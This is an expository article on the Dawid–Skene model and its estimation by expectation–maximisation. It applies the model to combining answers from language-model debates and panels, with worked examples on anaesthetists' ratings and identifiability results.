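# Dawid–Skene aggregation for language-model debate: the model, its estimation by expectation–maximisation, and its assumptions

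## Combining the answers of several language models

Dawid–Skene aggregation is a statistical method that combines conflicting answers from several sources into one when the correct answer is unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised it for medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different answers. The method estimates how often each doctor errs, and in which direction, from the records alone. It then gives more weight to the doctors who err less. Researchers later applied it to labels from crowds of paid online workers, and more recently to language models.

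People now often ask several language models, or several copies of one model, the same question and get different answers. Each model or copy is an agent, and each question they all respond to is an item. Every item has a true answer, and the task is to infer it from the responses.

### Debates and panels

In a multi-agent debate, the agents answer a question, read each other's answers, and answer again. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. Each agent first works alone. A program then pastes the other agents' solutions into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer, repeating this step for several rounds. In one problem, the agents had to find the number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent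 made a mistake in the algebra and answered 225, while the second correctly answered 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first corrected its count of rubies but not of emeralds, and answered 560. In the next round, it answered 595.

In that procedure every agent both solves and criticises. Other designs split the work between solvers, which answer the question, and reviewers, which mark a solver's answer and comment on it. *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for the split. First, an agent may be good at solving and poor at criticism, or the reverse. Second, when every agent reads every other, the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. A debate with reviewers produces two kinds of data, the solvers' answers and the reviewers' marks, and either can be wrong.

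In a panel, which is simpler than a debate, each agent responds once without seeing the others' responses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, for example, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers each label 1,000 pairs of sentences, judging whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In a debate, an agent that has read another agent's answer may repeat it, so five matching answers at the end of a debate are weaker evidence than five matching answers from a panel.

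Either way, somebody has to choose a rule for the final answer. The usual one is majority voting, which picks the answer that the most agents gave, whether or not they amount to more than half. There are three common alternatives:

- Some systems weight each vote by the agent's self-reported confidence, although, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, note, language models often express high confidence in wrong answers.
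- Others hand the debate to a single judge model, which makes the outcome depend on that one model's biases, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.
- A third group lets the agents continue until none of them objects, usually with a cap on the number of rounds, as Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, describes.

Each of these methods has some use. In a small test reported in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), weighting 16 sampled answers from one model by stated confidence beat a plain vote, though the paper advises checking this on the task at hand before relying on it. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that consensus beat voting by 2.8% on knowledge questions, while voting beat consensus by 13.2% on reasoning questions.

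The choice of voting rule matters because voting seems to account for much of the accuracy of a debate. Du and colleagues did find a clear gain from debate itself. With three copies of ChatGPT, accuracy on arithmetic was 67% for a single agent, 69% for a majority vote and 82% for a debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found something close to the opposite. They ran five copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven sets of test questions. A single agent averaged 72.1%, the best of several debate formats 73.8%, and a majority vote on the agents' first answers, given before they read one another's, 76.9%. On arithmetic, the vote reached 99% and no debate format exceeded 84%. The second study probably deserves more weight because it covers more tasks and a second model, on which voting also did better on average. It suggests that a good way of combining independent answers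 is useful with or without a debate, though it does not show that debate never helps.

### How a majority can be wrong

Suppose three agents answer a question with five options, A to E. One agent is right on 90% of such questions and the other two on 40% each. An agent that is wrong is equally likely to choose any of the four wrong options. The strong agent answers C and both weak agents answer A, so the majority answer is A.

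That is the wrong choice given what we know about the agents. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proved that the best possible rule is a weighted vote when agents err independently and their errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. With K options, an agent of accuracy x gets the weight ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)). Here the strong agent's weight is ln 36, or about 3.58, and each weak agent's is about 0.98, so C beats A by 3.58 to 1.96. If all five options were equally likely beforehand, the probability that C is correct is 78%, against 15% for A.

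Which answer wins depends on the agents' accuracies. If the two weaker agents were each right 60% of the time, their weights would add up to ln 36 and the item would be a tie; above 60%, the pair should win. With accuracies of 90%, 40% and 40%, majority voting with ties broken at random would be right about 68% of the time over many items, while following the strong agent would be right 90% of the time.

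Ai and colleagues also identify the case in which no rule improves on majority voting, which is when all the agents are equally accurate. Majority voting is therefore sensible for combining several samples from one model, but much less so for combining answers from a group of different models.

### Weights without an answer key

The weights above required the agents' accuracies, and measuring accuracy seems to require knowing the right answers. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, call this a "chicken-and-egg problem". In their example, radiologists judge whether a suspicious spot on a scan is cancer. Only a biopsy can settle the question, but biopsies are expensive and invasive, so a data set may contain several doctors' opinions of each image and no confirmed diagnosis. If one expert sits among a majority of novices who all make the same mistake, majority voting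 gives the novices' answer, and it is hard to see how anyone could identify the expert without the biopsies.

Sometimes it is sensible to collect labels for some of the items. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, needed only about 25 labelled items to estimate the reliabilities of the three models in their debates. When enough labels are that easy to get, the case for doing without them is weak. It is stronger when each label needs a scarce specialist, or when the questions keep changing and old labels are of little use for new items.

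Dawid and Skene contributed the idea, later taken up in work on crowdsourcing, that patterns of agreement across many items reveal how reliable each respondent is. Agreement is informative because correct responses to an item always match, whereas wrong ones can differ. In the five-option example, the strong agent and a weak one are both right on 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of items and choose the same wrong option on another 1.5%, so they agree on 37.5%. The two weak agents are both right on only 16% of items and share a mistake on another 9%, so they agree on 25%. Someone who saw only the responses to a thousand items would notice that one agent agrees with each of the others about 375 times, while those two agree with each other about 250 times. If that person also assumed that each agent does better than guessing, they could work out all three accuracies from the three agreement rates.

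The Dawid–Skene method estimates each agent's error rates from the whole table of responses, since they cannot be estimated from a single item. It uses expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between inferring the true answers and re-estimating the error rates.

There is some direct evidence that agreement among language models can replace an answer key when weighting their votes. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined the answers of nine small models to 1,560 questions, using a simplified version of the method with one reliability per agent. With weights learned from agreement alone, the group was right 76.9% of the time, two percentage points more than its best member. The same voting rule with weights fitted to known answers was not significantly more accurate, in the statistical sense, than with weights learned from agreement.

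### Error matrices, class priors and independence

One accuracy figure per agent leaves out the direction of its mistakes. A doctor who misses half of all cancers and a doctor who sees cancer everywhere may have the same accuracy, but their opinions call for different readings. The full Dawid–Skene model therefore gives each agent an error matrix, a table with a row for each possible true answer and a column for each possible response. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example with two categories, in a study where annotators marked which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. Their first annotator has this matrix:

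| True answer | Responds "sense 1" | Responds "sense 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Sense 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Sense 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The top row means that when the word has sense 1, this annotator responds "sense 1" 75% of the time and "sense 2" 25% of the time. The bottom row means that when the word has sense 2, the annotator responds "sense 1" 40% of the time and "sense 2" 60% of the time. Because this annotator leans towards sense 1, a response of "sense 2" is more informative. It is 2.4 times as likely when the word has sense 2 as when it has sense 1, while the corresponding ratio for a response of "sense 1" is about 1.9.

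The model also needs the class prior, the share of items whose true answer is each option. In the example, 20% of items have sense 1 and 80% have sense 2. Two more annotators now join the first. The second is right 65% of the time on sense 1 and 70% on sense 2, and the third is right 90% of the time on sense 1 and 80% on sense 2. The first two respond "sense 1" and the third responds "sense 2". The majority favours sense 1, but its posterior probability (the probability given the responses) is only 11%. Most of the reversal comes from the third annotator, who rarely responds "sense 2" when the truth is sense 1. Even with a class prior of half and half, sense 1 would have only about a 34% chance, and the 20% prior lowers this to 11%.

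Error matrices also account for agents that answer uninformatively or are consistently wrong. If all the rows of an agent's matrix are identical, its responses are unrelated to the true answer and cancel out of the calculation. When there are only two possible answers, an agent that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, once the model has identified which it is. Passonneau and Carpenter add that the model cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones if too many of the annotators are adversarial.

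The model also assumes that the agents' responses are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one agent's response gives no information about another's. Agents may still agree often, since they are all responding to the same facts, but the assumption rules out a tendency to err on the same questions.

The estimated accuracies can be badly wrong if the agents' errors are not independent. Suppose the two weak agents in the five-option example were near-copies of one model and always gave identical responses. Each would still be right only 40% of the time, but they would agree with each other on every item and with the strong agent on 37.5% of items. A calculation that assumed independence would therefore estimate the weak agents' accuracy at 100% and the strong agent's at 37.5%, and the resulting weights would favour the weak agents.

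Raykar and colleagues, who make the independence assumption for their radiologists, concede that it is not true in general, because nearly all doctors recognise an advanced cancer and so their labels coincide on the easy cases. The assumption is more doubtful for language models, which learn from overlapping text. Kohli estimates that the panel of nine judges carried about as much information as two independent voters. Debate also undermines independence by having the agents read one another's answers.

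Four kinds of evidence help to assess whether a method designed to combine doctors' judgements is reliable for language models. Mathematical proofs show what the estimates will converge to if the assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold for a given group of agents. Tests on human annotators, using questions with known answers, show how the method copes with real mistakes, though models may make different kinds of mistakes. Debate experiments measure the accuracy of a complete system, so it can be hard to separate the effect of aggregation from that of reviewing. Studies of panels of model judges measure how often models make the same mistake, which is the most direct check on conditional independence.

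## The Dawid–Skene model and how EM estimates it

### The anaesthetists' ratings

Dawid and Skene analysed data from five anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients before an operation. Each anaesthetist read a standard form about each patient and gave a rating from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist did this three times, several weeks apart, and the others did so once, so each patient has seven ratings. The data set, which R Documentation's *anesthesia* describes, has 315 ratings in total. All seven ratings agree for only 16 patients. In this example, the anaesthetists are the agents, the patients are the items, and a patient's real class of health is the unknown true answer.

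The 1979 estimates placed 18 patients in class 1, 19 in class 2, five in class 3 and three in class 4. They also included an error matrix for each anaesthetist. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, later refitted the model to the same ratings, with some changes to the method of estimation. They obtained this matrix for the second anaesthetist:

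| True class | Rates 1 | Rates 2 | Rates 3 | Rates 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

This anaesthetist tends to rate too high. A patient in class 2 gets a 3 about 31% of the time and a 1 only 7% of the time. Most of the five anaesthetists' errors are one point on the scale, but they are not all in the same direction.

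### The likelihood

Suppose that J agents respond to I items, each with K options. Let zᵢ be the true answer of item i, and yᵢⱼ agent j's response to it. The model has two sets of parameters:

- πₖ is the class prior of option k, the share of items whose true answer is k.
- θⱼ(k, l) is the entry in row k and column l of agent j's error matrix, the probability that agent j responds l when the true answer is k.

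The model assumes that responses arise in two stages. First, the item's true answer is drawn at random, with probability πₖ for option k. Each agent then responds according to the probabilities in the row of its error matrix for that true answer.

If the true answer of item i is k, the probability of all the responses to it is a product with one factor per agent, because the model assumes conditional independence. The true answer is unknown, so we add up these products over the K possibilities, weighting each by its class prior. The items are also independent of one another, so the probability of the whole table of responses is

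L(π, θ) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

The likelihood is a product over items, where each item's factor is a mixture over its possible true answers. In Passonneau and Carpenter's example with two word senses, the terms for one item are 0.00975 for sense 1 and 0.0768 for sense 2, which add up to a factor of about 0.087.

An agent that skipped an item contributes no factor to the formula's product for that item, and an agent that responded several times contributes one factor per response, as the first anaesthetist does with three ratings. The model treats the three ratings as independent evidence, which gives the first anaesthetist up to three times the influence of an equally accurate colleague. A language model that answered each question three times under one name would gain the same extra influence.

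Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the π and θ that make L as large as possible. There is no direct formula for these values. Taking logarithms turns the product over items into a sum, but each item still has a sum over true answers inside its logarithm, so the parameters can't be estimated separately. The model can also have many parameters. Each row of an error matrix must add up to one, as must π, so each has K − 1 free entries. This gives JK(K − 1) + (K − 1) free parameters in total, or 63 for the five anaesthetists and four classes.

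### The two steps of EM

An analyst who knew the true answers could estimate the error matrices by counting, and one who knew the error matrices and class priors could calculate the probability that each possible answer is correct. Since neither is known, EM alternates between these two calculations, using the latest estimates from each in the other.

The E-step computes the posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the true answer is k, given the responses, is the probability of the responses if it is k, times the class prior of k, divided by the overall probability of the responses. Writing qᵢ(k) for this posterior,

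qᵢ(k) = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ)

The denominator is item i's factor in the likelihood, so a program that computes the posteriors can get the likelihood with almost no extra computation. With many agents, the products become too small to store accurately, so programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, as in *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistical program Stan.

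The M-step re-estimates the parameters. If the true answers were available, the logarithm of the probability of the answers and responses together would be a sum over items of ln πₖ + Σⱼ ln θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ), with k the true answer of each item. Since they are not, EM takes the average of this quantity over the posteriors it has just computed:

Q = Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢ(k) [ln πₖ + Σⱼ ln θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)]

Every logarithm in Q contains a single parameter, so Q is easy to maximise. The part that involves the class priors is Σₖ Nₖ ln πₖ, where Nₖ = Σᵢ qᵢ(k) is the expected number of items whose true answer is k. The class priors must add up to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one option to another must bring no gain, which requires Nₖ / πₖ to be the same for every k. Each πₖ is therefore proportional to Nₖ, and since the Nₖ add up to the number of items,

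πₖ = (1/I) Σᵢ qᵢ(k)

The new class prior of an option is its average posterior. The same argument applies to each row of each error matrix:

θⱼ(k, l) = [Σ qᵢ(k) over the items where agent j responded l] / [Σ qᵢ(k) over all the items agent j responded to]

This is the ordinary share of responses, except that each item counts towards row k in proportion to the probability that its true answer is k.

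Zhao's university lecture *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)* (2026) works through a small example. Annotators mark five sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and the sentences' posteriors for "positive" are 0.10, 0.80, 0.93, 0.05 and 0.90, which add up to 2.78. An expert marked the second, third and fifth sentences positive. Their posteriors add up to 2.63, so the estimated probability that the expert marks a positive sentence positive is 2.63/2.78, or 0.95. Another annotator marked only the first four sentences negative. Their posteriors for "positive" add up to 1.88, so the estimated probability that this annotator marks a positive sentence negative is 1.88/2.78, or 0.68.

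After the M-step, the E-step runs again with the new parameters. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". No cycle can lower the likelihood, but EM may converge to a local maximum instead of the global one.

### Starting and stopping

EM needs a first guess at either the posteriors or the parameters. Usually, the majority vote on each item serves as its provisional true answer for the first M-step. Some programs use vote shares instead, so an item with five votes for one option and two for another starts with posteriors of 5/7 and 2/7.

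EM gets stuck immediately at some starting points. If every option has the same posterior on every item, each item counts equally towards every row of an agent's matrix, so the M-step makes the rows identical. Under these matrices, the agents' responses carry no information about the true answer, so the next E-step returns the same equal posteriors.

Starting EM from a majority vote avoids this. It also normally leads EM to the solution in which most agents are usually right. The likelihood alone does not favour that solution over the one in which most are usually wrong, because with two options and one accuracy per agent, swapping the names of the options and replacing every accuracy a by 1 − a leaves the likelihood unchanged.

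The procedure stops when another cycle would change little. Zhao suggests stopping when no posterior moves by more than about 0.0001, and says that EM typically takes 5 to 20 cycles, with most of the change in the first two or three. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid_skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation of a crowdsourcing library, gives default settings that allow up to 100 cycles and stop earlier if the loss, a measure of fit, changes by less than 0.00001. Stopping after a small change is practical, but it doesn't guarantee that EM has converged, because EM can also move slowly when it is still far from a maximum.

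### Zeros and smoothing

If an entry in an error matrix is zero, it stays zero in every later iteration of EM. Suppose θⱼ(k, l) = 0, meaning that agent j is estimated never to respond l when the true answer is k. The E-step then gives k a posterior of exactly zero on every item to which agent j responded l, however many other agents there are and whatever they responded. The numerator of the new θⱼ(k, l) in the M-step is the sum of these posteriors, so the new value is also zero.

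In the anaesthetists' data, EM can never move patients 2 and 36 into class 4 if it starts from a majority vote without any correction. Patient 2 got a 3 from the first anaesthetist on all three occasions, and 4, 3, 3 and 4 from the others. Patient 36 got 4, 3 and 3 from the first anaesthetist, and 4, 3, 4 and 3 from the others. The majority vote puts both patients in class 3 and leaves only patient 11, whose seven ratings were all 4, in class 4. The first M-step therefore estimates a zero probability that any anaesthetist rates a class 4 patient as anything but 4, which rules out patients 2 and 36 because each has several 3s.

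Dawid and Skene's estimates put patient 2 in class 4, even though five of the patient's seven ratings were 3. Patients 2, 11 and 36 are the only ones the second anaesthetist rated 4. Once EM assigns all three to class 4 with probability 1, its estimate of the probability that this anaesthetist rates a class 3 patient as 4 falls to zero, which rules out class 3 for patient 2. An estimate like this can therefore approach zero during the iterations even if it starts well above zero.

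Smoothing prevents this by adding a small constant s to every count, where the counts are sums of posteriors. A row entry becomes (count + s) / (total + Ks), so no entry can reach zero. Economist Writing Every Day's *What is truth?* (2025) describes s = 1 as the classic default. Passonneau and Carpenter added only a fraction of a count. They point out that smoothing is equivalent to giving each row a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one, and taking the most probable parameter values. A Dirichlet parameter of 1 + s then adds s to the count, so a parameter of 1 adds nothing. A prior that sets the parameter to 1 for every wrong response therefore still allows zeros if the program reports only the most probable values.

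A prior can also express the belief that agents are usually right. Pullin and colleagues give each row the equivalent of about eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct. They chose these numbers because they worked reasonably well in simulations. Stan's suggested prior assumes a higher share of correct ratings, about 83% with two options and 76% with five.

Such a prior has little effect on a row with many items behind it but can nearly determine a row with few. In the refit by Pullin and colleagues, only patient 11 is most likely to be in class 4, so the second anaesthetist's row for that class combines one real rating with about eight imaginary ones from the prior, of which 4.8 are correct. The real rating is also correct, which gives 5.8/9, or 0.64. This is close to the 0.65 in the table above, so that figure comes mostly from the prior.

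The refit also moved patients 2 and 36 from class 4 to class 3, and patients 12 and 38 from class 3 to class 2. With no answer key, we cannot tell which set of labels is better. But four of the 45 labels depend on the choice of prior and estimation method, and the 1979 estimates had put all four patients in the two rarest classes. Labels for rare answers are likely to be less reliable in language-model data too.

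Even with smoothing, the posteriors tend to be too confident, because EM computes them as if its estimates of the error matrices were exact. Pullin and colleagues compared this approach with one that averages over many plausible sets of parameters. For patient 3, who was rated 1 three times and 2 four times, the single best set of parameters gave a 98% probability of class 2, while averaging gave 62%. Both methods chose the same label, so the difference matters less when only the final answer is needed than when a system uses the posterior to decide whether to ask for another opinion.

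### The weight of a one-coin agent

The one-coin model replaces each error matrix with a single accuracy. Agent j is right with probability aⱼ and picks each of the K − 1 wrong options with probability (1 − aⱼ)/(K − 1). Rozza and colleagues used this kind of model for their nine language models.

To see how the votes combine, compare two options, k and m. The E-step's denominator is the same for both, so it cancels from the ratio of their posteriors:

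qᵢ(k) / qᵢ(m) = (πₖ / πₘ) × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ)

An agent that responded k contributes a factor of aⱼ divided by (1 − aⱼ)/(K − 1). One that responded m contributes the inverse, and one that chose some third option contributes a factor of 1, since it is equally likely to make that mistake in either case. After taking logarithms, each agent adds

wⱼ = ln((K − 1)aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ))

to the option it chose. The most probable option is the one with the largest total of these weights plus ln πₖ. When the class priors are equal, this is exactly the weighted vote that Ai and colleagues proved to be the best possible rule.

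With two options, an agent's weight is the log-odds that it is right, ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is its accuracy. An agent that is 90% accurate has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. One that is 60% accurate has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41, and five such agents have a combined weight of 2.03. If the strong agent answers X and all five weak ones answer Y, X is the better choice, with a 54% probability of being correct. A sixth weak agent answering Y would make Y the better choice.

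An agent that performs at chance has a weight of zero, and one that does worse has a negative weight, so its vote counts against the option it chose. Chance depends on the number of options, so an agent that is right 40% of the time is worse than guessing when there are two options but has a weight of 0.69 when there are four. The weight has no upper limit. With two options, it is 4.60 at 99% accuracy, 6.91 at 99.9% and infinite at 100%, which is the one-coin version of the problem with zeros. An agent that happens to agree with the provisional answers on every item would overrule all the others from then on.

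The M-step for this model sets each agent's new accuracy to the average posterior probability of the answers it gave, which is the expected share of its answers that are right.

### One iteration on ten items

Three agents, A, B and C, answer ten questions, each with two options, X and Y. All three agree on six questions, C disagrees with A and B on three, and B disagrees with A and C on one. A therefore agrees with the majority on all ten questions, B on nine and C on seven.

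Smoothing adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer for each agent. The starting accuracies are therefore 11/12, 10/12 and 8/12. These correspond to odds of being right of 11 to 1, 5 to 1 and 2 to 1. The class priors start out equal and so have no effect on the first E-step, which multiplies the odds of the agents that chose the majority answer and divides by the odds of any that did not:

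| Who disagrees | Items with majority X | Items with majority Y | Odds for the majority answer | Its posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 2 | 11 × 5 × 2 = 110 | 0.991 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 11 × 5 / 2 = 27.5 | 0.965 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 11 × 2 / 5 = 4.4 | 0.815 |

The majority answer is in doubt mainly on the item where B disagrees, because only C agrees with A there, and C is less reliable than B.

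In the M-step, A's expected number of right answers is 6 × 0.991 + 3 × 0.965 + 0.815, about 9.66. With smoothing, its accuracy becomes (9.66 + 1)/12 = 0.888. B's expected count is the same as A's on nine items, but only 1 − 0.815 = 0.185 on the item where it disagreed, so its total is 9.03 and its accuracy 0.835. C's count is 0.035 for each of its three disagreements, so its total is 6.87 and its accuracy 0.656. The estimates for A and C are lower than at the start because we started by treating the majority answer as certain, while the posteriors include the chance that it is wrong. B's estimate rises slightly, from 0.833, because the 0.185 it gains on the item where it disagreed is more than the 0.16 it loses on the other nine.

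The new class prior of X is the average posterior of X over the ten items. These posteriors sum to about 5.74 over the six items with an X majority and 0.09 over the four with a Y majority, so the class prior is 5.83/10 = 0.583. This gives X a slight advantage from the next E-step on. A second full iteration gives accuracies of 0.881, 0.830 and 0.657, close to those from the first.

The majority answer is still the best guess on all ten items, but EM has so far added an estimate of how far to trust each agent. This can decide the answer to a new item. Suppose that on an eleventh question A answers X while B and C answer Y, and that we use the parameters from the first iteration. The responses alone slightly favour Y, since A's answer gives odds of 7.9 for X, while the odds from B's and C's answers multiply to 9.7 for Y. But the class prior favours X by 1.4 to 1, so X has a probability of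 53%. If A had answered Y and the others X, the prior would have favoured the others' answer, and A's answer would have had a probability of only 37%.

The example also shows why smoothing matters with so few items. Without it, A's starting accuracy would be 10/10 and its weight would be infinite. The E-step would then give each of A's answers a posterior of 1, and the M-step would estimate accuracies of 100% for A, 90% for B and 70% for C. These are the rates at which each agrees with the majority, and further iterations would not change them.

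### The same update with full error matrices

The full model can use the same ten posteriors. The one-coin update adds up the posteriors of an agent's answers in a single total, whereas the full update sorts them by true answer and response. For C the sums are as follows:

| True answer | C responds X | C responds Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.85 | 0.98 | 5.83 |
| Y | 2.15 | 2.02 | 4.17 |

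The entry 2.15, for instance, comes almost entirely from the two items on which A and B answered Y and C answered X. Each contributes 0.965, and the other items on which C answered X add small amounts. Dividing each row by its total gives C's new error matrix. If we first add one to each of the four sums, C is right about 75% of the time when the true answer is X and 49% of the time when it is Y. The one-coin accuracy of 0.656 did not show this difference. In the next E-step, an answer of X from C would be weak evidence for X, because C also answers X on about half of the items whose true answer is Y.

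With full matrices, an agent no longer has a single weight, because the evidence in a response depends on the response and on which two options we are comparing. A 3 from the second anaesthetist multiplies the odds of class 3 over class 2 by about two (0.62/0.31), while a 2 from the same anaesthetist multiplies the odds of class 2 over class 3 by about seven (0.58/0.08).

Differences like this can be large in practice. Pullin and colleagues also fitted the model to the judgements of five dentists who checked dental X-rays for decay. The first four dentists recognised at least 90% of healthy teeth but missed between 29% and 59% of decayed ones. The fifth found 91% of decayed teeth but also reported decay in 31% of healthy ones. For 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay. According to the estimated matrices, that pattern of responses is about eight times as likely for a healthy tooth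 as for a decayed one, so a report of decay from the fifth dentist alone usually does not justify a diagnosis.

The full model needs more data. C's row for Y is estimated from about four items' worth of evidence. Even if we knew the true answers of four items, a rate near one half estimated from them would have a standard error of about 0.25, so the difference between 75% and 49% could easily be due to chance. With 125 items per row, the standard error would be about 0.04. In *The Dawid-Skene model with priors*, a worked example for another statistical program, PyMC3, five annotators labelled 500 items, 125 in each of four classes. One annotator was much more accurate than the other four. The majority vote was wrong on 36 items, and the full model, fitted by sampling many sets of parameters rather than by EM, was wrong on 21.

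An intermediate model, which Pullin and colleagues call class-conditional, gives each agent a separate accuracy for each true answer but, for each true answer, treats all wrong answers as equally likely. It has K parameters per agent, compared with one in the one-coin model and K(K − 1) in the full one. For the second anaesthetist, it estimates an accuracy of 0.59 on class 2 patients, almost the same as before. But it treats wrong ratings of 1, 3 and 4 as equally likely, so it doesn't capture the anaesthetist's tendency to rate too high.

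The choice of model depends on whether the options mean the same thing for every item. In medical ratings, class 3 has a fixed meaning, and an agent can tend to overuse it. In a multiple-choice test, the test writer may put the right answer under any letter, so the confusion-matrix row for "true answer C" reflects only an agent's preference for certain letters. The one-coin model is probably better there, especially with only a few hundred questions. The full model is better suited to fixed categories, such as whether a solver's answer is right or wrong, as long as each category has enough items.

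## Mathematical results on when the estimates can be trusted

EM returns error matrices and posteriors for any table of responses, even one with too little information to determine them. Several theorems establish when the information is sufficient, whether EM will find the right solution, and how many labels will still be wrong. All of them assume that the Dawid–Skene model, or a simpler version of it, is true.

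### Label switching

When the model is fitted to questions with five options, A to E, the likelihood stays the same if the class priors of A and B are swapped along with rows A and B in every agent's error matrix. The swap only changes the order of the terms in each item's likelihood. Every other reordering of the classes has the same effect, so 120 solutions fit equally well. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, call this "label swapping", and other writers call it label switching. They count a model as identifiable if only one set of parameters, up to such a renaming, could have produced the distribution of responses.

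To choose among the 120 solutions, we have to assume that the agents are better than chance on the whole, though not every agent needs to be. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) divides the agents into three groups and assumes that, within each group, the correct response is on average more probable than any particular wrong one. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) considers questions with two options and reverses all the labels if the estimated accuracies average below one half. Its proof requires the true average to exceed one half by about 5.5 percentage points for nine agents and 1,000 questions. A panel's average might be lower than that on trick questions, and the method could then reverse the labels.

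The one-coin model with three or more options is an exception. Rozza and colleagues proved that, when the options are fixed in advance, the responses determine every agent's accuracy as long as at least three agents do not perform exactly at chance, even if all the agents do worse than chance. Reordering the rows of a one-coin matrix moves accuracy entries off the diagonal, so with three or more options the result is no longer a one-coin matrix. With two options, swapping the rows gives another one-coin matrix, with accuracy 1 − a instead of a.

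That guarantee may require a lot of data. If there are five options and three agents are each right 30% of the time, any two of them agree on 21.25% of items. The same is true if the agents are each right 10% of the time. Only the rate at which all three agree differs, at 4.84% for the better agents and 4.66% for the worse ones. Telling these rates apart with reasonable confidence would take about 50,000 items.

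### Counting parameters and frequencies

The responses of J agents to one item can form K^J different patterns. The data can determine only the frequencies of these patterns, and K^J − 1 of the frequencies are free because they sum to one. If the full model's JK(K − 1) + (K − 1) parameters outnumber the free frequencies, infinitely many sets of parameters fit the data equally well.

| Options | Agents | Free frequencies | Parameters |
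|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 24 | 44 |
| 5 | 3 | 124 | 64 |

Two agents are never enough to determine the agents' accuracies from their answers alone, however many options there are. Suppose two options are equally common and two agents are each right 80% of the time. They give the same answer on 68% of items. Pairs with accuracies of 95% and 70%, or 100% and 68%, would also agree on 68%. Each of the four response patterns would have the same frequency in all three cases, so more items would not help to tell the pairs apart.

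People nevertheless apply the method to two agents. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a project that combined the labels of two language models in this way, starting EM from 400 human labels and using a prior that favoured correct responses. The human labels and the prior had to supply the information that a third agent would have provided.

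Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give the same count for medical tests with two outcomes. They apply the model to three radiologists who checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The radiologists missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of cases. The standard errors are large, between 11 and 17 percentage points, because only about 5% of the men had the condition.

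With three agents and two options, the model has as many parameters as there are free frequencies. It can therefore fit most tables perfectly, and a perfect fit is no evidence that the agents' errors are independent. In the X-ray example, the second radiologist appears to be the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that correlated errors by the other two would also be consistent with the findings. With a fourth agent, there would be six more free frequencies than parameters, which would let an analyst test how well the model fits.

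Even when there are enough frequencies, some may repeat information in the others. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Goodman with three possible true answers and four agents that can respond only yes or no. This model has 14 parameters and 15 free frequencies, which would seem to be enough. But the frequencies it can produce vary in only 13 independent directions, so some changes to the parameters leave every frequency unchanged. A simpler failure occurs with two options and three agents if one agent guesses at random. There are still seven parameters and seven free frequencies, but only two agents provide information about the true answer.

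### The three-view theorem

A theorem by Kruskal, which Allman and colleagues restate for models of this kind, gives a sufficient condition for three conditionally independent agents. It uses a property of each agent's error matrix now called the Kruskal rank, the largest number r such that every set of r rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If every class prior is positive and the three Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2K + 2, the distribution of responses determines all the class priors and error matrices, up to label switching.

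An error matrix whose rows are all linearly independent has a Kruskal rank of K. Three such agents have a total of 3K, which is enough whenever there are two or more options. With two options the total must be six, so each agent must have a rank of two and none may guess. With five options the total must be at least 12 out of a possible 15, so one agent can have a rank as low as two if the others have five. An agent with two identical rows has a Kruskal rank of one. It cannot distinguish those two true answers, so only the other two agents can help tell them apart.

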